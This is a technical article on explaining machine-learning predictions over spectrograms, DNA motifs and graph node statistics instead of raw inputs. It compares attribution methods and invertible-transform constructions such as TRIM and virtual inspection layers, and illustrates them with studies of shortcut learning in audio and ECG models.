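# Explaining a model in a feature space other than its input: spectrograms, sequence motifs and node statistics

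## Models of raw signals, sequences and graphs, and how their predictions are explained

Many machine-learning models work on data that people cannot read directly, such as the pressure measurements in a sound recording, a stretch of DNA thousands of letters long, or a graph linking thousands of people or molecules. An explanation of a prediction has to point to something in the input, but a single measurement or letter rarely means anything to a person. Researchers therefore often explain predictions using other features, such as the frequencies in a sound, short recurring patterns in DNA, or measures of a node's position in a graph. The input space is the form in which the model receives its data. The explanation space is the set of features used in the explanation, and the mapping is the rule that converts the input into those features. Mappings range from those that keep everything in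 the input to those that discard most of it, and how much a mapping keeps largely determines what researchers can claim about the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model does.

### Three kinds of input

A digital recording, or waveform, is a list of measurements (samples) taken at regular intervals. A recording of $L$ seconds with $f_s$ samples per second has $f_s \cdot L$ numbers, so one second at 8,000 samples per second has 8,000 numbers. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) trained a network on waveforms to recognise a spoken digit or the speaker's gender. Their dataset, AudioMNIST, holds 30,000 recordings of 60 people speaking the digits from zero to nine. They reduced each recording to 8,000 samples per second and padded it with zeros to exactly 8,000 numbers.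 The network classified the digit correctly in about 93% of the test recordings.

DNA is a string over the alphabet A, C, G and T. Networks need numbers, and the usual encoding, one-hot, gives each position four numbers, one for each letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. The stretch GATA becomes:

| | G | A | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
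| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Current models take very long stretches of DNA. AlphaGenome takes a million letters, or four million numbers in this encoding, and predicts thousands of measurements along the genome, including gene expression and where proteins bind (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*).

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, and each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. In a graph of four people, for example, Ana knows Ben, Cara and Dev, Ben and Cara know each other, and Dev knows only Ana. The model receives a table of who knows whom and each person's features, such as age and hobbies. A graph neural network processes this data by message passing, and *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks each layer into three computations. The network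 first computes a message along each edge from the current representations of its two nodes, which at the start are their features. It then combines the messages that arrive at each node, for instance by adding them. Finally, it computes the node's new representation from the combined message and the old representation. After one layer, Dev's representation depends on Ana's features, and after two layers it also depends on those of Ben and Cara, whom he does not know. A prediction about Dev, such as whether he will take up basketball, can therefore depend on nodes and edges beyond his direct connections.

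### Attribution, baseline and completeness

The most common explanations of such predictions are attributions, which are scores that measure how much each feature contributed to one prediction. For an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a model $f$ whose output is a single number (in a classifier, the score of one class), an attribution method returns scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$. The score $\phi_i$ is positive if $x_i$ raised the output and negative if $x_i$ lowered it. For a one-second recording of 8,000 samples, the method returns 8,000 scores.

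A feature's contribution only makes sense in comparison with its absence, but most models cannot take an input with missing values. Many methods therefore use a baseline $x'$, a reference input whose values stand for absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model score near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. For sound, the equivalent is silence, a list of zeros. DNA has no equally obvious choice, because four zeros at a position do not represent any letter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) reports sensible results when the reference holds the background frequencies of the four letters at every position.

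Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta, and relevance propagation has a closely related property called conservation. It lets a reader treat scores as shares of a total. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

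However, completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so a poor split can also satisfy it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives an example for a linear classifier, in which the output is divided among the features in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. The scores add up correctly, but every feature then counts as evidence for the predicted class, including those that are evidence against it.

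### Five attribution methods

Gradient × input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input needs a single backward pass through the network, and for a linear model it gives each feature exactly its term in the sum. On one-hot DNA it reduces to the gradient for the letter present, since all other entries are zero. Its weakness is that it uses only the slope at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, and so is the attribution, although the feature accounts for the whole output. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found a comparable failure on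 DNA. They trained a network to recognise artificial sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG, and in the sequence they plotted, gradient × input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, found both patterns. One plotted sequence does not show how common the failure is.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over the whole way from the baseline to the input:

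$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the slope for that feature, and integrating this rate gives $f(x) - f(x')$. In the flat example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the feature receives $2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. The result depends on the baseline, and each result is correct for the baseline used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this dependence with the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature receives one half. From $(1, 0)$, the second feature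 receives the full change because it is the only one that changes along the path.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses no integral and instead passes the output back through the network layer by layer. It starts by setting the relevance of the output neuron to $f(x)$. Each neuron $j$ then distributes its relevance $R_j$ over the neurons $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

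$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection. If a neuron with relevance 8 receives contributions of 3 and 1, it passes on 6 and 2. If it receives 3 and −1, it passes on 12 and −4, which again add up to 8. This is conservation: every layer carries the same total, and the scores of the input features add up to $f(x)$. Constant terms in the network (biases) complicate the matter, since they absorb relevance unless the rule hands their share on to the inputs.

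Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many rules satisfy. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a common variant, ε-LRP, gives the same scores as gradient × input when all the network's nonlinearities are ReLUs. In such networks it therefore has the same problem with flat regions. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different LRP scores, so the scores depend partly on how the function is implemented.

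Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the joint winnings of a group among its members. Here the players are the features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and the others are absent, for instance at their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average effect on joining the features already present, over all orders in which the features could arrive:

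$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that once $v$ is fixed, no other additive attribution satisfies completeness together with two further conditions. An absent feature must receive zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The choice of $v$ stays open. Setting absent features to values drawn independently of the rest and averaging over the values they would plausibly take given the rest agree only if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey point out, and neighbouring samples of a waveform are far from independent. The exact computation also needs $2^n$ evaluations of $v$,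 which is out of the question for 8,000 samples, so software estimates the values from a sample of orders or subsets.

Occlusion is the simplest of the five. It replaces one feature by its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = x_i']}).$$

Removing features one at a time works on any model, even one whose inner workings are inaccessible, but it takes one run per feature. Removing a single sample from a waveform changes almost nothing, so people often remove whole patches, and the patch size affects the scores. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and found that the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. The DNA version, in-silico mutagenesis, replaces a letter with each of the other three. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate explanations of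 genomic models, lists it among the most common methods in that field, along with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and saliency maps (the gradient not multiplied by the input).

Three small functions show how much the methods can differ. For each, the baseline is zero and the output rises by 1 from baseline to input.

| Method | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at 2 | $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
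|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The table omits LRP because its scores depend on the network and the propagation rule as well as on the function. Gradient × input and occlusion each violate completeness in at least one case in the table. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy it in every case but still disagree about the minimum. Integrated gradients credit only the smaller number because it sets the output, while Shapley values split the credit because both numbers are necessary for the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

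### Frequencies, motifs and node statistics

All five methods score the features the model receives. The other feature spaces that people use for explanations are based on a few older ideas from signal processing, biology and network analysis.

The Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of waves. For a signal of $N$ samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$,

$$x_m = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_k \cos\!\left( \frac{2\pi k m}{N} + \varphi_k \right).$$

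The amplitude $r_k$ is the strength of wave $k$, and the phase $\varphi_k$ sets where in its cycle the wave starts. The transform computes the amplitudes and phases from the samples, and the formula above, the inverse transform, recovers the samples exactly. In a one-second recording, wave $k$ completes $k$ cycles per second for $k$ up to half the sampling rate, and the values for higher $k$ mirror the earlier ones. A pure tone of 440 cycles per second oscillates across all 8,000 samples of the waveform, but its frequency description consists of one amplitude and one phase, plus their mirror image.

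Speech and music change over time, but a single transform of the whole recording does not show when a frequency occurred. The short-time Fourier transform cuts the signal into short, usually overlapping windows and transforms each one separately. A spectrogram plots the result with time on one axis, frequency on the other and amplitude as brightness. Becker and colleagues used windows of 455 samples, about 57 milliseconds, starting 35 samples apart, and trained a second network on the resulting spectrograms, cropped to 227 by 227 values. Like most spectrograms, theirs kept the amplitudes and dropped the phases, which the inverse transform needs. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* that the original signal can be rebuilt exactly if the phases are kept and the windows cover every sample.

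A sequence motif is a short recurring pattern in DNA, RNA or protein. Many DNA motifs mark places where a particular protein attaches. Proteins of the GATA family, for example, tend to bind where A or T is followed by GATA and then A or G. Since binding sites vary, biologists usually write a motif as a table of the preference for each letter at each position, and draw it as a sequence logo, in which taller letters show stronger preferences. A motif can occur anywhere in a sequence, and more than once.

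A node statistic is a number that describes a node's place in a graph. The degree is the number of neighbours a node has. Ana's is 3, because her neighbours are Ben, Cara and Dev. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of neighbours that are themselves connected. Ana's is ⅓, because only Ben and Cara are connected, out of three possible pairs. Betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that run through a node. Ana's is 2, because Ben and Cara can each reach Dev only through her.

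### From the input to its description

*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2026) writes $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input as the model receives it, $T$ for the mapping to the explanation space, and $z = T(x)$ for the input as described in that space. For a sound, $x$ can be the 8,000 samples, $T$ the Fourier transform, and $z$ the list of amplitudes and phases.

Mappings differ in how much of $x$ they preserve. An invertible mapping, such as the Fourier transform, loses nothing, so the model can run on the description by first applying the inverse, as $f \circ T^{-1}$. An invertible mapping with a residual describes only part of the input in readable form, such as the amplitudes, and holds the rest, such as the phases, fixed so that the input can be rebuilt. Masks over parts divide one input into pieces, such as stretches of a recording, and describe it by a list of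 which pieces to keep or remove. Pattern discovery gathers high-scoring stretches from many inputs and groups similar ones, as the program TF-MoDISco does for DNA according to *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026). A one-way summary, such as a list of node statistics, takes the same values for many different inputs, so the graph that the model received cannot be recovered from it.

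## Why an explanation over the raw input can fail

People can understand an explanation only if its units mean something to them. Scores on the words of a film review work well because readers know the words and can see why "dull" counts against the film. But a single sample of a waveform covers only an eighth of a millisecond, and one A in a stretch of DNA looks like any other. A node's index is only its row in the table of edges, and renumbering the nodes leaves the graph unchanged. The model may also depend on a pattern spread over many of these units, such as the pitch of a voice. Each unit then receives a small share of the credit, and even if every share is correct, the reader cannot tell what the model used.

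A linear model shows this exactly. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 8,000 samples by the matching value of a 440 Hz wave and adds up the products, and suppose its input is that same wave. With silence as the baseline, all five attribution methods described above give sample $n$ the same score:

$$\phi_n = w_n x_n = \cos^2\!\left( \frac{2\pi \cdot 440\, n}{8000} \right).$$

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the detector's output of 4,000, so completeness holds. But no sample receives more than 0.025% of the total, and a plot of the scores shows 880 identical stripes per second. When the signal is described by frequency instead, the whole output is attributed to 440 Hz and its mirror image.

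### A network with two filters

Kechris and colleagues built a small network by hand so they would know exactly how it works. Its inputs are single waves, with frequencies around 1 Hz in one class and around 4 Hz in the other. The network has two filters, short lists of weights that slide along the signal. One passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passes those above. A ReLU then sets the negative half of each filtered wave to zero, and an average over time gives one output per filter. If the input wave has amplitude $a$ and the filter multiplies it by $b$, the output is $ab/\pi$. A slow wave therefore activates the first output and leaves the second near zero, while a fast wave does the reverse.

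For this network, integrated gradients over time produced a map of periodic stripes, which did not make clear how the input led to the output. Over frequencies, the map had a single peak, at 1 Hz for the slow wave and 4 Hz for the fast one. This matches how the network works, since each filter responds to one range of frequencies.

However, the position of the peak is weak evidence, because any model would have produced it. The input contains only one frequency, so every other frequency is at its baseline value of zero, and integrated gradients assign zero attribution to a feature that equals its baseline. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the output, so the one frequency present receives all of it. Only the height of the peak depends on the network. Kechris and colleagues derived that the height equals $ab/\pi$, so measuring it for waves of many frequencies shows how strongly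 each filter passes each frequency.

Signals that mix several waves are a better test. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal of 2,560 samples. When they computed relevance for each point in time, it was spread almost evenly across the signal. They also computed relevance for each frequency, using a localisation score that compares the relevance on the frequencies that defined the label with all positive relevance. The score was 0.94 out of a possible 1, and still 0.80 in a version of the task with strong random noise, which contains every frequency.

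Mixing also causes trouble in real recordings. Kechris and colleagues examined a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor worn on the wrist, which also picks up the wearer's movements. Heartbeat and movement add up in every sample of the signal, so a high score on a sample doesn't show which of the two the network used. Photographs have less of this problem because a near object hides whatever is behind it, so a pixel usually shows one object. Scoring frequencies instead of samples can separate heartbeat from movement. In one recording, where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the scores peaked at the true heart rate and at twice that rate. In another, where it was off by about 27 beats, they peaked at frequencies unrelated to the heart.

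### Features that have no location

In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) describe a "systematic failure" of attribution methods on what they call latent features. These are properties of the whole signal, such as a dominant frequency or a trend, that are not located at any one point.

Their longer study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), tested this in ten experiments on artificial signals made of sine waves. In four of them, the class depended on a shapelet, a short distinctive stretch that took up a fifth of the signal. In the other six, it depended on a latent feature, which was the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave. The researchers trained six classifiers and explained them with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods that query the model on altered inputs, LIME and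 Kernel SHAP. The resulting maps were not interpretable when the class depended on a latent feature. Most of these failures were not due to poor classifiers, since all six reached accuracies of 91% to 97% on the frequency tasks and at least 92% on the amplitude tasks, although two were close to guessing on phase.

Part of the failure is inevitable because a map over time has no entries for frequency, so it cannot show which frequencies matter. Better scores would not help, because they would still be assigned to points in time.

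The scores themselves can also be wrong, and restating them in frequencies would make them easier to read but would not correct them. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) used artificial data in which several features change over time, and explained only networks with more than 95% accuracy. On one dataset, the methods found the right moments but not the features that carried the information then. On two others, many combinations of network and method missed the informative features altogether. *Don't get me wrong* (Loeffler, Lai and colleagues) adds that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same time-series model.

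### Two shortcuts that were hard to see over time

Unreadable units matter most when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reason. Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately created such a case with AudioMNIST, a dataset of spoken digits. They added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, only to the recordings of "zero". They then trained one network on the altered dataset and another on the original. Both reached about 94% accuracy, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. But when the researchers added the noise to other digits too, the first network classified 98% of all noisy recordings as zero.

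The researchers then compared LRP maps of the two networks for the same spoken zero. In the maps over time, relevance was spread fairly evenly across the spoken part for both networks. The only visible difference was that the map for the network with the shortcut also showed relevance at the beginning and end of the recording, where nobody is speaking. In the maps over frequency, that network's relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. The normal network relied on the fundamental frequency of the voice, which sets its pitch, and on its harmonics, the multiples of that frequency.

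Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that such a shortcut can be detected only in the frequency view. Their own maps suggest a weaker conclusion. The time map showed relevance in silent stretches, which should make a careful reader suspicious, but it did not show what was wrong. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had added the noise themselves.

The second case involves a network that sorts heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs) into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the time map highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract, which is also where a cardiologist would look. The frequency map, however, assigned a large part of the relevance to frequency zero, which is the average level of the signal. Across the test set, frequency zero was the most relevant component for 44.3% of beats, and the share was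 higher still for normal beats. Every sample contributes equally to the average, so a time map cannot show it at any particular point.

Vielhaben and colleagues call this a shortcut as well, since cardiologists do not diagnose from the average level. The evidence is weaker than for the noise shortcut, which the 98% result established independently of any map, because this conclusion comes from the relevance scores. The average may also carry some medical information. The beats were all padded to the same length, so the average could partly reflect how long a beat lasted, and timing helps to distinguish types of heartbeat. Even so, the time map was misleading, because it matched what a doctor would expect and did not show that the average mattered.

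### Why not train on readable features?

If a model takes frequencies as its input, its attributions are already in readable units. *What about the Latent Space?* recommends this kind of preprocessing when prior knowledge suggests which features matter. But a model trained on frequencies may solve the task differently from the original model, in which case its explanation does not apply to the original.

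Vielhaben and colleagues compared two networks of the same design that classify a speaker's sex from AudioMNIST recordings. The network that took the waveform as input reached 92% accuracy, and the one that took the amplitudes of the frequencies reached 98%. The researchers converted the waveform network's relevance scores into scores for frequencies, without changing the network. The correlation between the two networks' scores was then only 0.43 on average.

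| Speaker | Typical fundamental frequency | Most relevant to the waveform network | Most relevant to the frequency network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 85–155 Hz | 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz | 83–160 Hz, plus a few frequencies between 293 and 436 Hz |
| Female | 165–255 Hz | 182–255 and 392–487 Hz | 157–253 Hz and 18–20 Hz |

The waveform network used the fundamental frequency and its harmonics. The frequency network relied mostly on the fundamental, and for female speakers also on frequencies around 19 Hz, which are noise. An explanation of the frequency network would therefore have misrepresented the waveform network. It is uncertain how much of the difference comes from the input format, since two waveform networks trained from different random starting points might also differ somewhat. Whatever the cause, an explanation of a model already in use has to be computed from that model,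 though it can be expressed in units other than the model's input.

### When the raw view is enough

An explanation over the raw input is less likely to fail when the pattern is compact. The motif GATA is four neighbouring letters, so a reader can recognise it from high scores on those letters. A single letter can also matter in its own right, for example to a geneticist who wants to know whether one mutation changes a gene's activity. A node can too, if it represents a known person or protein.

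Sounds and sensor readings also differ in how far their patterns spread, and Vielhaben and colleagues accept that the time view may be more informative when the relevant characteristics are localised in time. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, measured how concentrated an explanation is on a scale from 0, where all features score the same, to 1, where a single feature has all the credit. They trained their models on time samples only and explained them both over time and over frequencies. With DeepLIFT and one common type of network, they obtained these values:

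| Data | Over time | Over frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Engine noise | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Power use of kitchen appliances | 0.94 | 0.78 |

An engine hums continuously, but an appliance switches on at a particular moment, so an explanation for the appliances is already compact in time, and moving to frequencies would spread it out. A compact explanation leaves people fewer features to look at, though they may still not understand it.

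An explanation can mark the right part of the input without showing what pattern the network used there. Rezaei and Liu also made artificial signals in which a small zigzag determined the class, and added a trend and several repeating cycles. The network classified these signals perfectly, and DeepLIFT marked the right place, but the trend and cycles hid the shape of the zigzag. It became visible when Rezaei and Liu split the signal into components and explained each one separately.

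ECGs are a natural candidate for the raw view because doctors already read them as curves over time. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (Beck and John, 2025) explains a network that classifies single heartbeats. In its examples, DeepLIFT and a gradient-based method highlighted the sharp peak of a pacemaker-triggered beat and the widened QRS complex of a left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. For premature beats, the maps often did not match medical reasoning and varied between beats of the same type. The maps that did match were easy to read. But the ECG network that relied on the average level also had a time map that looked medically sensible, so such a match cannot rule out a shortcut.

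### Which units do readers understand?

Whether a unit is readable also depends on the reader. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw on their experience building machine-learning tools for experts in five fields. They argue that decision makers often need features closer to the real world than those the model uses, and that developers should convert features back into such a form for explanations. This is an argument for a separate explanation space, but it comes mostly from work with tabular data rather than audio, sequences or graphs.

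In two of their projects, however, the experts preferred the raw data. One model flagged computers that might be under an attacker's control, using features such as the number of failed domain lookups. Security analysts found the lookup logs more useful because they needed to see which domains a computer had tried to reach. Surgeons and other clinicians often learned more from a patient's pulse curve than from its average. These examples are consistent with the idea that units must be meaningful, because analysts can interpret a domain name and doctors can interpret a pulse curve, although neither expert would get much from a single sample.

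Even a plainly worded feature can confuse people if they cannot see how it relates to the outcome. In another project, a model estimated the risk to children in possible abuse cases. One expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the predicted risk, and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked people without special training which explanations they preferred. They collected 4,970 responses from 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed a model's prediction with two explanations, and participants chose the one they thought was better. Some explanations highlighted parts of the input, while others showed similar examples from the training data. The table gives the percentage of times participants chose each type when it was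 shown.

| Data | Similar examples | Best-liked highlighting method |
|---|---|---|
| ECG | 84.8% | 42.0% |
| Audio | 70.9% | 48.1% |
| Images | 89.6% | 50.8% |
| Text | 43.7% | 70.4% |

Participants preferred highlighting only for text, where the units are words, which fits the idea that people need meaningful units. But they preferred similar examples even for images, although the highlighted part of a photograph is usually easy to recognise, so unreadable units cannot be the whole reason for that preference.

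The study also measured what people liked, which can differ from what helps them understand a model. Jeyakumar and colleagues noticed that highlighting sometimes fell on silent parts of a recording or flat parts of an ECG, and thought this made the highlighting less popular. Yet in the time map, relevance in silence was the only clue to the pink-noise shortcut. An explanation that people reject because it looks odd may accurately describe a model that behaves oddly.

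Experts may also choose differently from the general public. Beck and John showed five clinical professionals two ways of explaining an ECG classification. One was a highlighted ECG, and the other showed how the ECG would have to change for the model to call it normal. All five preferred the highlighting. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study did not include similar examples as an option.

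None of these three studies asked readers to compare a map over samples with a map over frequencies. The evidence that frequency maps are clearer comes mainly from researchers' own reading of them, often in experiments where they already knew the answer.

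## Explaining the same model through an invertible transform

When a transform is invertible, researchers can explain a waveform model in frequencies without retraining it. They take three steps:

1. Describe the input in the new features, $z = T(x)$.
2. Put the inverse transform in front of the model, which gives a new function $g(z) = f(T^{-1}(z))$.
3. Apply an attribution method to $g$ at the point $z$, with the transformed baseline $z' = T(x')$ if the method needs one.

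The transform and its inverse cancel, so $g(T(x)) = f(x)$ for every input, and the model's weights do not change. For a sound, $g$ takes a list of frequencies, rebuilds the 8,000 samples from it and passes them to the network.

Gradient-based methods work on $g$ through the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k} = \sum_n \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n} \, \frac{\partial x_n}{\partial z_k}.$$

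The slope for a frequency is the sum of the slopes for all samples, each multiplied by how fast that sample changes with that frequency's coefficient. Occlusion and Shapley values set some frequencies to their baseline values, rebuild the signal and run the model on it, so they need no slopes.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ and the input is $(3, 1)$, so the output is 2. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, so gradient × input gives the scores 3 and −1.

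The scaled sum and difference can serve as new coordinates:

$$s = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The inverse is $x_1 = (s + d)/\sqrt 2$ and $x_2 = (s - d)/\sqrt 2$. Putting it in front of the model gives

$$g(s, d) = \frac{s + d}{\sqrt 2} - \frac{s - d}{\sqrt 2} = \sqrt 2 \, d.$$

| Coordinates | Values | Slopes | Gradient × input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
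| $x_1, x_2$ | 3, 1 | 1, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| $s, d$ | 2.83, 1.41 | 0, 1.41 | 0, 2 | 2 |

Both rows describe the same function correctly, but only the second makes it obvious that the model ignores the sum. The totals agree for any linear invertible transform, because each $x_n$ is then the sum over $k$ of $z_k \, \partial x_n / \partial z_k$. Multiplying the chain rule for $\partial f / \partial z_k$ by $z_k$ and adding over $k$ therefore gives the sum over $n$ of $x_n \, \partial f / \partial x_n$.

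Transforming the scores themselves as if they were a signal would be a mistake. The scaled sum and difference of 3 and −1 are 1.41 and 2.83, so the sum would get a third of the total, although the model does not use the sum. For the same reason, the Fourier transform of a heatmap over time only describes how the heatmap oscillates and is not an attribution to frequencies.

### How researchers developed the construction

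Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, gave the construction a general definition and called it TRIM, short for transformation importance:

$$\mathrm{TRIM} = \mathrm{attr}\big(f \circ T^{-1};\; M \odot T(x)\big).$$

Here attr is any method that explains single predictions, $M$ is a mask, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $T$ is the Fourier transform and $M$ is 1 inside a frequency band and 0 outside it, TRIM scores the part of the input that lies in that band. The researchers developed TRIM for a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps.

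They mostly combined TRIM with contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen part of the input through the network by splitting every activation into a share $\beta$ that comes from that part and a remainder $\gamma$. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) gives the rules. A linear layer multiplies both shares by its weights and divides its bias between them in proportion to their absolute values. At a ReLU, the new $\beta$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ and the new $\gamma$ is the rest of the output. The chosen part's score is the value of $\beta$ at the network's output. The method suits the Fourier transform because a frequency band and the remaining frequencies, each transformed back, add up to the original signal.

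To test TRIM with several attribution methods, Singh and colleagues generated 500 artificial datasets in which the label depended on whether one randomly chosen frequency exceeded its median. They trained a network on each and checked whether the method ranked that frequency highest. Contextual decomposition failed in 0.4% of cases, DeepLIFT in 3.6%, SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) in 4.0% and integrated gradients in 4.2%. Since the Fourier transform loses no information, these errors come from the attribution methods or the trained networks. The task is easy, though, because the label depends on only one frequency.

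Two later methods apply the same idea to wavelets, short wave-like pieces of different sizes and positions that add up to a signal or image. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) uses TRIM with the plain gradient as the attribution. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) multiplies the model's gradient by the derivatives of the inverse wavelet transform, and also adapts integrated gradients.

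Plain gradients depend on how the new coordinates are scaled. In the two-number example, the slope for the difference is 1.41 with the factor $1/\sqrt 2$ and 1 without it, while gradient × input is 2 either way. Plain gradients also ignore how strongly a component is present. In the task of detecting four frequencies, their localisation score was only 0.51, compared with 0.94 for LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Vielhaben and colleagues attribute the equal scores of those three methods to the network being only slightly nonlinear.

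Vielhaben and colleagues' version of the construction, the virtual inspection layer, adds two layers in front of the network. One computes $T$ and the other undoes it, so the output stays the same, and the scores are read between them. Such a pair can also go between any two layers of the network. Their main addition was a shortcut for LRP that passes existing scores for the samples back through one more layer, without running the whole network again.

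Rezaei and Liu described the construction as a wrapper that works with any one-to-one function and any existing explanation method, and they tried it with nine methods. They presented this as more general than the inspection layer, which they incorrectly said works only with LRP. Vielhaben and colleagues had already used their layer with integrated gradients, gradient × input and plain gradients. Rezaei and Liu did add a set of transforms designed to fix particular problems with explanations.

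One of these transforms addresses a problem with the baseline. Researchers often shift a time series to have a mean of zero, after which zero no longer means "nothing happening". The transform subtracts the minimum, making the lowest value zero, and stores the minimum as an extra entry so that the step can be reversed. But changing that entry shifts the entire series, and most methods gave it a very large score. Rezaei and Liu left this score out, so the remaining scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

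Kechris and colleagues worked out the construction for integrated gradients, including transforms that produce complex numbers. They point out that it allows baselines that are hard to define over samples, such as the same recording with one frequency band removed. All other frequencies then match the baseline, so they score zero, and the scores within the band add up to the change in output that the band causes.

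### Relevance propagation through the Fourier transform

The shortcut for LRP follows from the inverse Fourier transform, in which wave $k$, with amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, contributes

$$a_{kn} = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N} \cos\!\left( \frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k \right)$$

to sample $n$, and $x_n = \sum_k a_{kn}$. In terms of the complex Fourier coefficients $y_k = r_k e^{i\varphi_k}$, the inverse transform is a linear layer without a bias. Vielhaben and colleagues feed the real and imaginary parts of $y_k$ into this layer as separate inputs, so that every score is a real number, and then add the two scores. The two parts together contribute exactly $a_{kn}$.

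LRP passes relevance back in proportion to contributions, so frequency $k$ receives the fraction $a_{kn}/x_n$ of the relevance $R_n$ of sample $n$. Adding over all samples gives

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{a_{kn}}{x_n} R_n = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N} \sum_n \cos\!\left( \frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k \right) \frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

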